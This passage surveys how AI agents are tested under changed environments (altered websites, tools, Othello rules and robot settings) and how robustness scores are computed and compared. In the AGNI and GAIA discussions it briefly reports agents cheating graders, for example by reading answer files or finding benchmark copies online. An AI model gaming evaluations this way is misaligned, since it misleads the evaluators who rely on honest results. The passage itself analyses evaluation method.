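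Even a small rule change can substantially reduce the performance of agents that use websites. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran every task under normal conditions and six altered ones. They tested eight models and, for comparison, computer science graduate students. The agents' scores below are the average percentage of checkpoints passed, where a checkpoint is an intermediate or final step such as filling in a form correctly.

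| Condition | Agents' average | Steps people needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 54% | 7.0 |
| Extra and disguised code in the page | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Rotated, resized and displaced elements | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Pop-up windows interrupt | 43.0% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% | 7.7 |

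People passed every checkpoint in every condition. The double-click rule added less than one step for people but roughly halved the agents' average score. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents rely on learned conventions and fail to revise them when a page responds differently.

That is plausible, but two other factors probably contribute. The first is the limit of 100 steps per run. Under the unannounced rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 97.7 steps and GPT-5.2 averaged 95.7, so most of their runs must have reached or come close to the limit. With more steps, the models might have discovered the rule in some of those runs. The second is people's experience with other computers. People have double-clicked on icons for decades, so when a click only highlights an item, they will probably try a double click next.

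Action failures add steps that no agent can avoid. Each action failed with probability 0.35, so a task that normally takes seven steps should take about 7/0.65, or 10.8, if the user repeats each failed action. People needed 10.3. An evaluator who counts steps should compare agents with a baseline that includes these extra steps, because nobody could reliably finish in seven.

### Where the changes come from

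Researchers can design changes by hand, generate them with a program or derive them from the way an agent solves a task. The changes in HackAtari and JAXtari are designed by hand, as are StressWeb's six conditions. Designers who work by hand know what each change is supposed to test, but the process is laborious. JAXtari still has no changes for several of its games, including Asterix and Berzerk.

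Generating changes is faster. It also helps because, as Ying and colleagues point out, a game stops being new once agents and their developers become familiar with it. They therefore propose that a benchmark should be a process that keeps producing games, for example by altering the rules, goals or number of players in existing ones. They still want people to play the results, since a program can easily produce a valid game that makes no sense to anyone.

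In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated successive versions of an online shop and an airline booking system. Their program, ProEvolve, represents each system's data and tools as a graph. It can add a capability such as paying in instalments, add a shortcut that replaces several tool calls with one, or remove a tool. Because the graph includes dependencies, the program can carry each change through to the rest of the system. It produced 200 versions of the shop and 20 of the airline system, with 15 tasks for each version.

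Averaged over the five models tested, success in the shop was 0.52 in the original, 0.57 after additions, 0.58 after shortcuts and 0.42 after removals. Li and colleagues interpret these results as the effects of three kinds of change, but they applied the changes in sequence, so the version with tools removed also contains the earlier additions and shortcuts. They also generated new tasks for each version, so the rise after additions might mean that the models benefited from new tools or that the new tasks were easier. Separating these effects would require making each change to the original shop and keeping the tasks the same wherever possible.

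A generated change may also have no effect on the agent. If an agent never uses a certain folder, moving that folder tests nothing. Singh and colleagues, whose tests for terminal agents appeared earlier, avoid this with a program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). GPT-5.5 attempts each original task eight times. A model then reads the attempts and lists the unstated assumptions the successful ones relied on, such as the presence of a particular version of a program. AGNI proposes changes that break one of these assumptions by altering what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do or how the system responds.

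The changes derived from GPT-5.5's attempts were also relevant to other models. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts involved the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7% succeeded by getting around it. Average success on the three sets fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points.

The rankings of some models also changed. On the set with the largest average drop, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (94.5% versus 92.7%) but fewer of the changed versions (61.9% versus 74.7%).

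Targeting one model's assumptions can bias comparisons between models, though the direction of the bias is unclear. AGNI's changes target GPT-5.5's habits, which should put that model at a disadvantage. But AGNI keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts, which favors GPT-5.5 by excluding tasks that only other models might solve. Using several different models to find assumptions and check solutions would reduce both biases. Searching for the environments where an agent does worst takes this targeting further, and it makes an average over those environments harder to interpret.

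### Checking each changed environment

Every changed environment needs a working solution, because otherwise a broken test looks like a failing agent. AGNI writes a reference solution for each changed task and confirms that it passes and that the original reference solution now fails, which shows that the change matters. A model then reads GPT-5.5's successful attempts to check that they dealt with the change, and AGNI discards the task if any attempt cheated the grading program.

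Such checks are worthwhile because generated environments contain bugs. In ProEvolve, 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions had no defects in their tools. Li and colleagues filter out versions with known defects before making further changes. Without this filter, about one in eight versions in the airline benchmark would have been faulty.

A solution also has to be **discoverable by acting**. Reverse Othello looks like the ordinary game until someone wins, so an agent that never sees the result of a finished game cannot learn that the goal has changed. The agent must also be able to find the evidence within its budget. If one wrong move ends the only permitted run, the agent might discover a hidden rule only when it can no longer use it.

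An evaluator can measure how much of a drop comes from having to discover the change by running the test again and telling the agent what has changed. Singh and colleagues did this on one of their sets of tasks, adding the information to the instructions without saying how to respond. The added information recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the difficulty therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance, and the rest from acting on it.

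Announcing the double-click rule in StressWeb had a much smaller effect, recovering only 5.1 of the roughly 28 points lost on average. But the notice was on the web page, where an agent could overlook it. Putting it in the task instructions would better test whether agents can follow the rule once they know it.

An agent may also notice a change without revising its strategy. In Singh and colleagues' analysis of individual attempts, GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have concluded that Grok-4.20 failed to notice the changes.

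The third requirement is a **known level of difficulty**. Delfosse and colleagues admit that HackAtari has no standard scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a performance drop hard to interpret. People can serve as a reference, as they did for HackAtari and StressWeb, and Ying and colleagues suggest using people's learning curves as well as their difficulty ratings. But difficulty can differ between people and machines, as the double click shows.

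Another option is to train a new agent on the changed environment. If it eventually does as well there as an agent trained on the original environment does in the original, the change hasn't made the task much harder, and the old agent's performance dropped mainly because of what it had learned. This used to be slow for Atari games, but in JAXtari a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. However, the new agent's score reflects difficulty after long practice, and a game that is easy after 100 million steps may still be hard to figure out in ten minutes.

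Finally, the evaluator should **withhold the environments from developers**. Keeping individual tasks secret is only partly effective if developers know how the evaluator makes them. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks and tested it on unseen ones. After ordinary training, it solved 11.1% of the changed test tasks. When AGNI's changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, it solved 27.6%, while its success rate on unchanged tasks was nearly the same (56.9% and 56.2%).

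That improvement is real and useful to people who use such agents, but it is evidence that the model had learned to handle AGNI's style of change, which is a weaker claim than that it can handle changes nobody prepared it for. A careful evaluator would withhold whole types of change, not just new examples of types that are already public.

### How the mix of changes sets the score

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of environments with a changed appearance and 40% of those with a changed rule. If four fifths of the tests are appearance changes, its average is

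0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%.

If only one fifth are appearance changes, its average is

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%.

The agent is the same in both cases. A second agent that succeeds in 60% of environments of either kind would trail it by 12 points on the first set of tests and lead by 12 on the second. The two agents would tie if the tests were evenly divided between the two kinds.

The mix of changes can also affect how real agents rank. In StressWeb, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49.1% over the two conditions that alter how a page looks or is coded, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 46.6%. With the two double-click rules, Opus averaged 34.0% and Sonnet 28.5%. In a test made up only of these four conditions, Sonnet would lead by 0.9 points if four fifths of the tasks had altered pages, and Opus would lead by 3.9 if one fifth did. Sonnet's lead is small enough to be noise, but the general point doesn't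 depend on it. Over all seven StressWeb conditions, the two models average 43.7% and 43.6%, which hides their different weaknesses.

In ProEvolve, Qwen3-235B had the highest success rate of the five models in the original shop (0.59) and the lowest after tools were removed (0.36). After additions it scored 0.63, so it would rank very differently on a benchmark with mostly removals than on one with mostly additions.

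Results also depend on how severe the changes are. StressWeb sets the probability of a failed action to 0.35, but it could have used 0.1 or 0.6. Singh and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that varied in how much a weaker model's success fell after the change. This gives a useful spread of difficulty, but the average drop of 30.7 points partly reflects their selection and doesn't estimate how much performance would fall after a typical change to a real computer.

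A mix can also become unbalanced by accident. A program can produce a thousand colour schemes in the time it takes someone to design and check one good rule change. If each environment counts equally, the changes that are easy to generate will dominate the average. Delfosse and colleagues average the scores within each game before calculating overall scores, so that a game with four variations doesn't count more than a game with one. This gives the games equal weight, but the weight of each kind of change still depends on which variations they made.

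The weights should ideally reflect how often each kind of change occurs where people will use the agent. A company whose website changes its layout every week and its checkout rules once a year should give much more weight to layout, unless failures after a rule change do far more harm. If nobody has such data, the evaluator can weight each kind equally and publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights. In either case, the evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, because someone who chose them afterwards could report any average from 40% to 80% for the first agent in the example above.

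## Combining changes in one environment

Environments with only one change each omit situations that people will encounter. A company may redesign its website and change its checkout rules in the same week, and an agent that copes with either change alone may not cope with both at once.

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested five systems on simulated robot arms in *THE COLOSSEUM*, a benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 kinds of change, including new object colours, different lighting and a moved camera. One system, PerAct, learned from 100 demonstrations per task with none of these changes. It put a basketball through a hoop every time in normal conditions, and in 48% to 100% of attempts under each of the 11 changes that apply to this task. With every change made at once, it never succeeded.

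The same system closed a laptop lid in 96% of normal attempts, in 80% to 100% under each single change, and in 80% with all the changes together. The single-change scores gave some sign of a difference between the two tasks, since extra objects on the table had already cut the basketball score to 48%, but no sign of the 80-point gap under the combined changes.

### How manageable changes become unmanageable

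One reason is that an agent may have to handle several changes within the same budget. Suppose an Othello program has 60 seconds to prepare, and needs 40 seconds to detect a new capture rule and another 40 to find a good strategy for a new board size. It has time for either change but not both.

A second change can also remove the backup that helped an agent cope with the first. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Some use two cameras, one showing the whole scene and one on the robot's wrist. When they blacked out the first camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. When they blacked out both, success fell to almost zero. They didn't black out the wrist camera alone, but its images clearly helped the models cope without the other view.

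A third reason is that an agent's mistakes affect what it does later. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study language-model agents that use software tools, point out that each action's result enters the agent's history and influences every later decision. An agent that misreads an unusually worded request may call the wrong tool. If the tools have changed too, it may attribute the strange output to them and never reread the request.

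### Interaction depends on the scale

To test two changes together, an evaluator needs results from four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs in the original environment, 60% with a structural change, 50% with a rule change and 35% with both. An interaction is the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't predict. Its size and even its direction depend on how the evaluator makes the prediction.

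| Method | Calculation | Prediction | Observed result (35%) |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Add the losses | 80 − 20 − 30 | 30% | 5 points better |
| Multiply the ratios | 80 × (60/80) × (50/80) | 37.5% | 2.5 points worse |

Each prediction corresponds to an assumption about which runs the changes make fail. Out of 100 runs, 80 would normally succeed. The structural change alone makes 20 of these fail, and the rule change alone makes 30 fail. If these are entirely different runs, 30 successes remain, which is the prediction from adding. If the rule change makes the same share of otherwise successful runs fail whether or not the structure has changed, 37.5 remain, which is the prediction from multiplying. If the 30 runs include all 20 that fail under the structural change, 50 remain.

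Statisticians often use a third scale, the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 in the original environment, 1.5 to 1 with the structural change and 1 to 1 with the rule change. Multiplying the odds ratios gives predicted odds of 0.375 to 1, or a success rate of 27.3%, so the observed 35% again looks better than expected.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Adding losses is useful for planning how many extra failures to expect, but it can predict a success rate below zero. Multiplying ratios is more natural if each change independently causes a share of the runs to fail. An evaluator who claims an interaction should say which scale they used and publish all four success rates.

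Some interactions appear on every scale that keeps the scores in order. For example, blocked cells might lower an agent's success from 80% to 60% under ordinary rules but raise it from 50% to 65% in Reverse Othello. Estimates of interactions are also imprecise because they depend on four noisy results. With 100 independent runs per condition, the 5-point difference in the table would have a standard error of about 9 points.

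### Every layout with every winning condition

The most thorough design is a full crossing, which pairs every option for one factor with every option for the other. Yoo, Kim and Kim's *The Expanded Othello AI Arena* combines seven layouts with eight winning conditions to make 56 environments. The agent can see the layout but must infer the winning condition solely from how games end. It has 2,000 games in each environment to do this, normally playing against itself. Developers may train the agent on other environments beforehand.

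Four of the layouts are 8×8 boards, one ordinary and three with obstacles in or near the corners. The other three are random boards of 6×8, 10×10 and 12×10. The random boards differ from the ordinary one in more than size, so the suite can't isolate the effect of size.

The eight winning conditions combine each of two goals with each of four restrictions. The table gives the win rates of one baseline agent, Adaptive Minimax, against a player that moves at random.

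| Restriction | More discs wins | Fewer discs wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Wide range: the winner must hold 50–80% of discs, or 20–50% | 54.3% | 77.9% |
| Narrow range: 50–60%, or 40–50% | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| 10-turn limit | 90.0% | 84.3% |

Adaptive Minimax looks ahead through possible moves and has two parts that improve by simulated evolution. One estimates the value of each square, and Yoo and colleagues evolved it in advance on many layouts. The other evolves within each environment and uses game results to adjust what the agent aims for. Each generation takes 100 games, so the budget allows 20 generations. The second baseline uses PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the Atari experiments. It improved little after an early plateau, even with 10,000 games, which Yoo and colleagues attribute to how little information a game's final result provides.

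Under the narrow ranges, most games ended in draws. On a full 8×8 board, a player who needs between 50% and 60% of the discs to win must finish with 33 to 38, and finishing with more than 38 produces a draw. Adaptive Minimax drew about 73% of its games against the random player in both narrow conditions. In the condition where the player with more discs wins, it drew 92.9% of its games against the PPO agent and won none.

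Yoo and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to avoid losing but couldn't control the final count precisely enough to win. Another possible explanation is that these rules make draws hard to avoid, since a losing player can escape by giving away discs until the opponent has too many. Results from a third program, MCTS-100, make this less likely. It plans by simulating games and has direct access to the winning condition, and it beat the PPO agent in 73.6% of games in one narrow condition and 67.9% in the other. Wins were therefore possible against that opponent, at least for a program that knew the goal.

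The table also shows a large interaction between reversing the goal and using the wide range. Reversing the goal alone lowers Adaptive Minimax's win rate by only 1.4 points, while the wide range lowers it by 41.4 points under the original goal of having more discs. The expected win rate with both changes is 52.9% if the losses are added and 53.5% if the ratios are multiplied. The actual rate is 77.9%, about 25 points higher than either estimate.

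One possible reason is that a good player can easily finish with more than 80% of the discs against a random opponent, but finishing with less than 20% is hard when every move captures discs. For the PPO agent, the combined result was only 5 to 6 points better than predicted, so the size of the interaction depends on the agent as well as the game.

These figures are averages over the seven layouts, however, so they do not show any interaction between layout and winning condition. An average of 54.3% could mean about 54% on every layout, or 95% on four and zero on three. The per-layout results in the full paper show which is the case. A model with separate effects for layouts and winning conditions uses 14 numbers to describe the 56 environments. Describing how the two factors interact takes another 42, which cannot be recovered from the averages in the table.

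The per-layout results may still be imprecise, because the published percentages are consistent with 20 games per layout against the random player and only two per layout between the baseline agents.

### Covering pairs with fewer environments

A full crossing soon requires too many environments to test. Five factors with four options each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. But 16 well-chosen environments are enough to include every pair of options from any two factors. No smaller set could do this, because any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of options.

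The grid below is one such set for Othello, with four board sizes as rows and four patterns of blocked cells as columns. The three digits in each entry give the options for the capture rule, the winning condition and the starting position.

| | Cells 1 | Cells 2 | Cells 3 | Cells 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Size 1** | 111 | 234 | 342 | 423 |
| **Size 2** | 222 | 143 | 431 | 314 |
| **Size 3** | 333 | 412 | 124 | 241 |
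| **Size 4** | 444 | 321 | 213 | 132 |

For example, the environment in the second row and third column has board size 2, blocked-cell pattern 3, capture rule 4, winning condition 3 and starting position 1. For any two factors, each of the 16 pairs of options appears in exactly one environment. If some combinations are impossible to play, the evaluator may need a few more environments to cover the remaining pairs.

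Software testers call sets like this covering arrays and use them to test programs with many settings. The method works well when a bug depends on only one or two settings. It is less clear that agents' failures depend on so few changes, and the design has several weaknesses as a measure of robustness.

First, it misses most combinations of three options, because the 16 environments contain only 160 of the 640. If an agent fails only when a certain board size, capture rule and winning condition occur together, there is a three in four chance that the failure would be missed.

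Covering a pair also doesn't measure its effect. Each environment contains ten pairs of options, and when an agent fails, any of them could be responsible, as could a single option or a larger combination. Statistical analysis can't separate these causes either, because estimating an average and the separate effects of all five factors takes 16 numbers, and there are only 16 data points. An interaction would therefore look like an effect of some other factor.

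If option 1 is the ordinary setting for each factor, the top-left environment is ordinary Othello and each of the other 15 contains exactly four changes. A weak agent might fail in all 15, and the evaluator would learn little about why.

Adding the 15 environments with a single change would help, and would bring the total to 31. Testing every pair of changes without any others present would require another 90 environments, or 106 including ordinary Othello and the single changes. It would take less work to start with the 31, using the covering array to find problems, and then undo one change at a time to help explain surprising failures.

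### Evidence from robots

Fei and colleagues ran one of the few systematic tests of paired changes. They tested a model called OpenVLA-OFT under six kinds of change, separately and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. In their main experiment, the model succeeded 97.1% of the time without changes, which is the baseline for the predictions below.

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both | Adding predicts | Multiplying predicts |
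|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Background and sensor noise | 85.8% | 71.5% | 51.1% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Object layout and lighting | 71.8% | 82.1% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Object layout and robot's starting pose | 71.8% | 39.1% | 24.4% | 13.8% | 28.9% |
| Camera and robot's starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 19.1% | −0.7% | 23.1% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that combined changes are consistently harder than expected from the separate changes. They measure this using the covariance between the two changes among successful runs, which is negative exactly when the combined result is below the prediction from multiplying ratios. The covariance was negative for all 15 pairs, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

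On the adding scale, eight of the 15 pairs did better than predicted, including all five that involved the robot's starting pose. Changing the starting pose alone lowers performance by 58 points, so a second change can't lower it much further. The other seven pairs did worse than predicted on both scales, which is stronger evidence that those changes make each other more harmful. For example, a new background lowers performance by about 11 points on its own, but by about 20 when the image is already noisy.

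In the COLOSSEUM, Pumacay and colleagues report that single changes reduce success by 30–50%, while all the changes together reduce it by at least 75%. With all the changes applied, PerAct's average over the 20 tasks fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. Seven of the changes apply to every task, and multiplying their separate effects gives a predicted success rate of about 10%, without counting the other seven. Adding the losses instead gives a rate below zero. We should expect a large drop from so many changes even if none of them interact, so the drop isn't evidence of interaction. Pumacay and colleagues didn't test pairs systematically, so their averages neither support nor contradict the finding from LIBERO-Plus.

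Training PerAct with all the changes present tested whether the combined environments were harder in themselves. Its success under those conditions rose to 27.5%, still 7 points below the original result. Much of the first agent's drop therefore came from not having trained with the changes, and some probably from harder tasks.

Their attempt to validate combined changes in the real world is less convincing. They compared three simplified combinations with realistic scenes, such as a cluttered workbench, over five trials of ten attempts each. For a combination of four changes, they report a strong correlation, with an *R*² of 0.83. But the correlation in the listed scores is negative, which *R*² doesn't show. Trials with higher scores in the simplified version are paired with lower scores in the realistic one. There is also no obvious reason to pair the trials in order. The averages are more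 informative. Success was lower in the realistic scene for all three combinations, by 12 to 18 points.

Researchers still mostly report results for one change at a time. The 10,030 tasks in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark fall into seven categories of change, and its tests of paired changes were a side experiment. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a new method raised success from 80.2% to 88.4% with a changed camera and from 77.5% to 88.3% with sensor noise. These results don't show how the robot would do with both changes at once.

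### When two changes need two remedies

Sometimes each change alone is enough to make an agent fail, so combining changes cannot lower its performance further. An evaluator can still learn something by testing remedies. In *ActionShift*, Attri studied the interface between a robot's control program and its motors. The program outputs a list of numbers, and the interface determines which axis each number moves, in what direction, how far and after what delay. It also determines whether a number means a distance to move or a position to reach, which frame of reference applies and how the gripper responds. Attri hid all seven properties while keeping the tasks and physics the same.

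The programs for picking up and pushing a cube succeeded almost every time when the interface was known, but almost never when it was hidden. Attri then added an adapter that makes a few test movements, infers the interface and translates the program's outputs. The adapter restored success to 98.7% for picking and 100% for pushing with combinations of properties seen in training, and to 97.5% and 98.7% with new combinations of the same properties.

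This suggests that new combinations needn't be difficult if the agent understands the parts. However, the adapter had a lot of help because it chose from a list of nine possible interfaces. An adapter given only the properties that could vary succeeded in 45.8% of picking attempts with familiar combinations. Methods that had to learn to identify the interface without either kind of help succeeded in at most 1.5%.

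Longer delays caused a separate problem because the original program had never learned to act several steps ahead. Attri therefore trained another program to plan for delays. The table gives success rates with delays of two to four steps.

| Control program and interface | Picking | Pushing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original program, interface known | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| Original program, interface inferred | 2.2% | 11.7% |
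| Delay-trained program, interface known | 52.8% | 41.5% |
| Delay-trained program, interface inferred | 36.0% | 38.7% |

Inferring the interface achieved very little without a program that could handle the delay. Attri also reports that delay training couldn't make up for a hidden interface. On robots with both problems, the two remedies together raised picking success from 0.5% to 36%, but someone who tested each one alone might have concluded that neither was useful. The experiments were all in simulation, so real robots could respond differently.

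### Joint changes for language-model agents

Evidence for language-model agents is more limited. ReScopeBench, for instance, has only two mixed changes. Lv and colleagues made a broader test, OpenAgent, in which they trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate correct examples and another by trial and error with rewards. Both became very good at the original tasks, which involved looking up places and doing calculations. Lv and colleagues then altered the requests, the tools or the tools' responses.

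One test changed all three together by moving the agent from looking up addresses to registering medical patients. The agent still had to search for options, select one and confirm it. The version trained on examples did significantly worse in the new domain, while Lv and colleagues report no comparable drop for the version trained with rewards.

A single change was harder for that version. Lv and colleagues reversed the required order of two tools, so the agent needed the second tool's output before it could call the first. The instructions stated the new order, but both versions did much worse and often followed the old order. An agent can therefore cope with many simultaneous changes if its plan still works, but fail after one change that requires a new plan.

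The medical test measures how well each agent handles a new domain as a whole, which may be what a user wants to know. But it can't show which part of the domain caused the trouble, or whether the new requests, tools and responses interact. Measuring an interaction would require testing them separately as well as together.

Lv and colleagues also found that training an agent for one kind of disturbance often didn't prepare it for others. Before extra training, the agent trained on examples lost 45.3 points when a tool's response directed it to use a different tool. Adding unexpected responses to its training reduced this loss to 3.2 points. But when a necessary tool had failed and no alternative existed, the same agent acknowledged only 1.7% of the time that it couldn't complete the task. With training on three kinds of disturbance, the loss was 5.3 points and the agent acknowledged that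 it couldn't complete the task 99.6% of the time. Each test applied only one disturbance, so the results don't establish whether the broader training also helps when several occur together.

### Counting changes

One way to summarise an agent's robustness to combined changes is to count how many it can withstand. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) propose a version of this for agents that learn from demonstrations. They define a distance between environments, such as the number of items one must add or remove to turn one environment's description into the other's. An agent's generalisation boundary is the greatest distance from its training environments at which its average success is still above a chosen threshold. They haven't yet tested the idea in experiments.

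The boundary would distinguish an agent that declines gradually from one that does well up to a point and then fails suddenly. But it is flawed because success may not fall steadily with distance. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs at distance one, 60% at distance two and 92% at distance three, its boundary at a 90% threshold is three, despite the poor results at two. Stopping at the first distance where success falls below the threshold would fix this.

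The harder problem is that environments at the same distance can differ greatly in difficulty. Lv and colleagues' reversed tools would count as a small change and their medical domain as a large one, but the reversed tools were harder for the agent trained with rewards. In LIBERO-Plus, all 15 combinations have two changes, but success ranged from 19.1% for a new camera position and starting pose to 67.1% for a new background and lighting.

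## Putting different environments on one scale

Scores from different environments often have different units. In the Atari experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, a PPO agent scored 99 in Boxing, where the maximum is 100, and 13,525 in Kangaroo. In an average of the raw scores, a 1% improvement in Kangaroo would count for more than going from 0 to a perfect score in Boxing. Othello has a milder version of this problem, since a 20-disc lead amounts to more than half the squares on a 6×6 board but only a fifth of those on a 10×10 board.

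Success rates aren't fully comparable across environments, even though they all run from 0% to 100%. A rate of 60% may be poor in an easy environment but the best possible in a hard one. Evaluators therefore compare each score with a reference, such as an expert's score, the agent's own score before the change or the best possible result. The choice of reference can determine which agent looks most robust.

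### Rescaling between a random player and an expert

A common method in Atari research is to place each score between that of a random player and that of an expert:

*N* = 100 × (*s* − *r*)/(*e* − *r*),

where *s* is the agent's score, *r* is the random player's and *e* is the expert's. The result is a normalised score, with 0 for random play and 100 for expert play. If a random Othello player averages 20 discs on some board and an expert averages 50, an agent that averages 44 gets 80.

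The method works badly when the expert and random reference scores are close together. The people in Delfosse and colleagues' study averaged −2.8 in ordinary Boxing, while the PPO agent scored −1 after a colour change had reduced it to the level of random play. If these were the two references, the denominator would be −1.8, and a perfect raw score of 100 would become a normalised score of about −5,600. Skilled players would make a better reference, but a game with a fairly small gap can still dominate the average. An agent with normalised scores of 1,000 in one game and 0 in nine others averages 100, the same as an expert.

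In a robustness test, the evaluator also has to decide whether to measure new reference scores after each change. If the expert's score comes from the ordinary board, a drop in the agent's score on the changed board partly reflects any increase in difficulty. Measuring a new expert score removes much of that effect, but requires someone to play every changed environment well.

It takes less work to use the lowest and highest scores in the table as references. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) rescaled the results of 20 agents in 54 Atari games this way. But an agent's normalised score then depends on which other agents are in the table. In the invented example below, agent H scores 200 in the first game and 0 in the second.

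| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average before H joins | Average after H joins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E | 100 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| F | 60 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E ranks above F until H is added. F then ranks above E, although neither has played another game, because H's high score shrinks the scaled difference between E and F in the first game. Using the same reference scores for every comparison prevents this.

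### Comparing an agent with its own baseline

An evaluator can avoid outside references by comparing an agent's results before and after a change. The absolute drop is the baseline score minus the changed score. Singh and colleagues' adaptation gap, described earlier, is an example. Rabanser and colleagues instead use the capped ratio from the first section:

robustness = min(changed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1).

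Their two benchmarks were GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline customer-service tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Besides the format changes mentioned earlier, which might turn "14:00" into "2:00 PM", they made tools sometimes fail, for example by timing out, and had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of hurried users. All three kinds of perturbation kept each task's meaning the same. An agent's robustness is the average of the three ratios.

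Most models scored close to 1 for tool failures, as they did for format changes, while scores for rewording varied more between models, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased question, though the design of the test probably explains part of this. In their published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls are given a fault, but the testing program then tries up to three times to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls.

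The ratio also doesn't measure how good an agent is. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, a page of the study's public tracker, lists one agent with 37.8% accuracy and a robustness of 0.98, and another with 74.7% accuracy and a robustness of 0.95. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives a rough estimate of accuracy under perturbation, 37% for the first agent and 71% for the second. The agent with the lower ratio still answers nearly twice as many questions correctly. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a similar pair, one agent with 44.6% accuracy and a robustness of 0.98, and another with 83.1% accuracy and a robustness of 0.94.

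This is partly intentional, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted their measures to be separate from accuracy. But it means nobody should choose an agent by the ratio alone. An agent could even improve its ratio by doing worse on the original tasks.

Cheating can raise the ratio too. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes several ways agents could get GAIA's answers during testing, including reading a file in a directory they could access and finding copies of the benchmark online. The team has since blocked these methods. An agent that copies an answer will probably copy it however the question is worded, so a leak can inflate robustness as well as accuracy.

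Even for honest agents, equal ratios can describe very different losses. An agent whose success rate falls from 98% to 96% has almost the same ratio as one that falls from 50% to 49%, but the first now fails twice as often. Ratios also need a meaningful zero. In Boxing, the PPO agent's fall from 99 to −1 gives a ratio of about −0.01. If the game added 100 points to every score, the same performance would give 0.50.

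### What the cap at 1 hides

The cap scores an improvement the same as no change. When Delfosse and colleagues stopped the traffic in Freeway, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8, a ratio of 2.02 that the cap reduces to 1. A player who scored 17.7 both times would also get 1, despite failing to take advantage of a much easier game.

On Princeton University's τ-bench page, 17 of the 39 component scores are 1.00. Readers can't tell whether those agents were unaffected or did better after the change. The difference matters because an improvement may mean that the changed tasks were easier or that the baseline was low by chance.

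The cap also turns random variation into an apparent loss. Suppose a change has no real effect on an agent, but the measured ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The average ratio is 1, but capping lowers it to 0.95. Publishing the uncapped ratio would fix both problems.

Even without the cap, the ratio wouldn't show which tasks an agent gained and lost. An agent that solves 50 tasks before a change and a completely different 50 afterwards has a ratio of 1. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the agent's result on each task with its result on the changed version of that task.

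### Points or percentages

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built their test from such pairs. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work with software applications. Each clean task has 12 perturbed versions, each of which alters one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. The alteration removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error.

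All ten models lost performance on both benchmarks. The table gives the averages and some individual results.

| Benchmark and model | Clean | Perturbed | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APEX-Agents, average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon, average | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |
| APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 46.6% |
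| Toolathlon, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 24.7% |
| Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |

The perturbations lowered scores by a larger percentage on Toolathlon but by more points on APEX-Agents. Xu and colleagues prefer percentages because a model that scores low without perturbations has fewer points to lose. That is a good reason to use percentages when comparing the two benchmarks, and so is the difference in grading, since only APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

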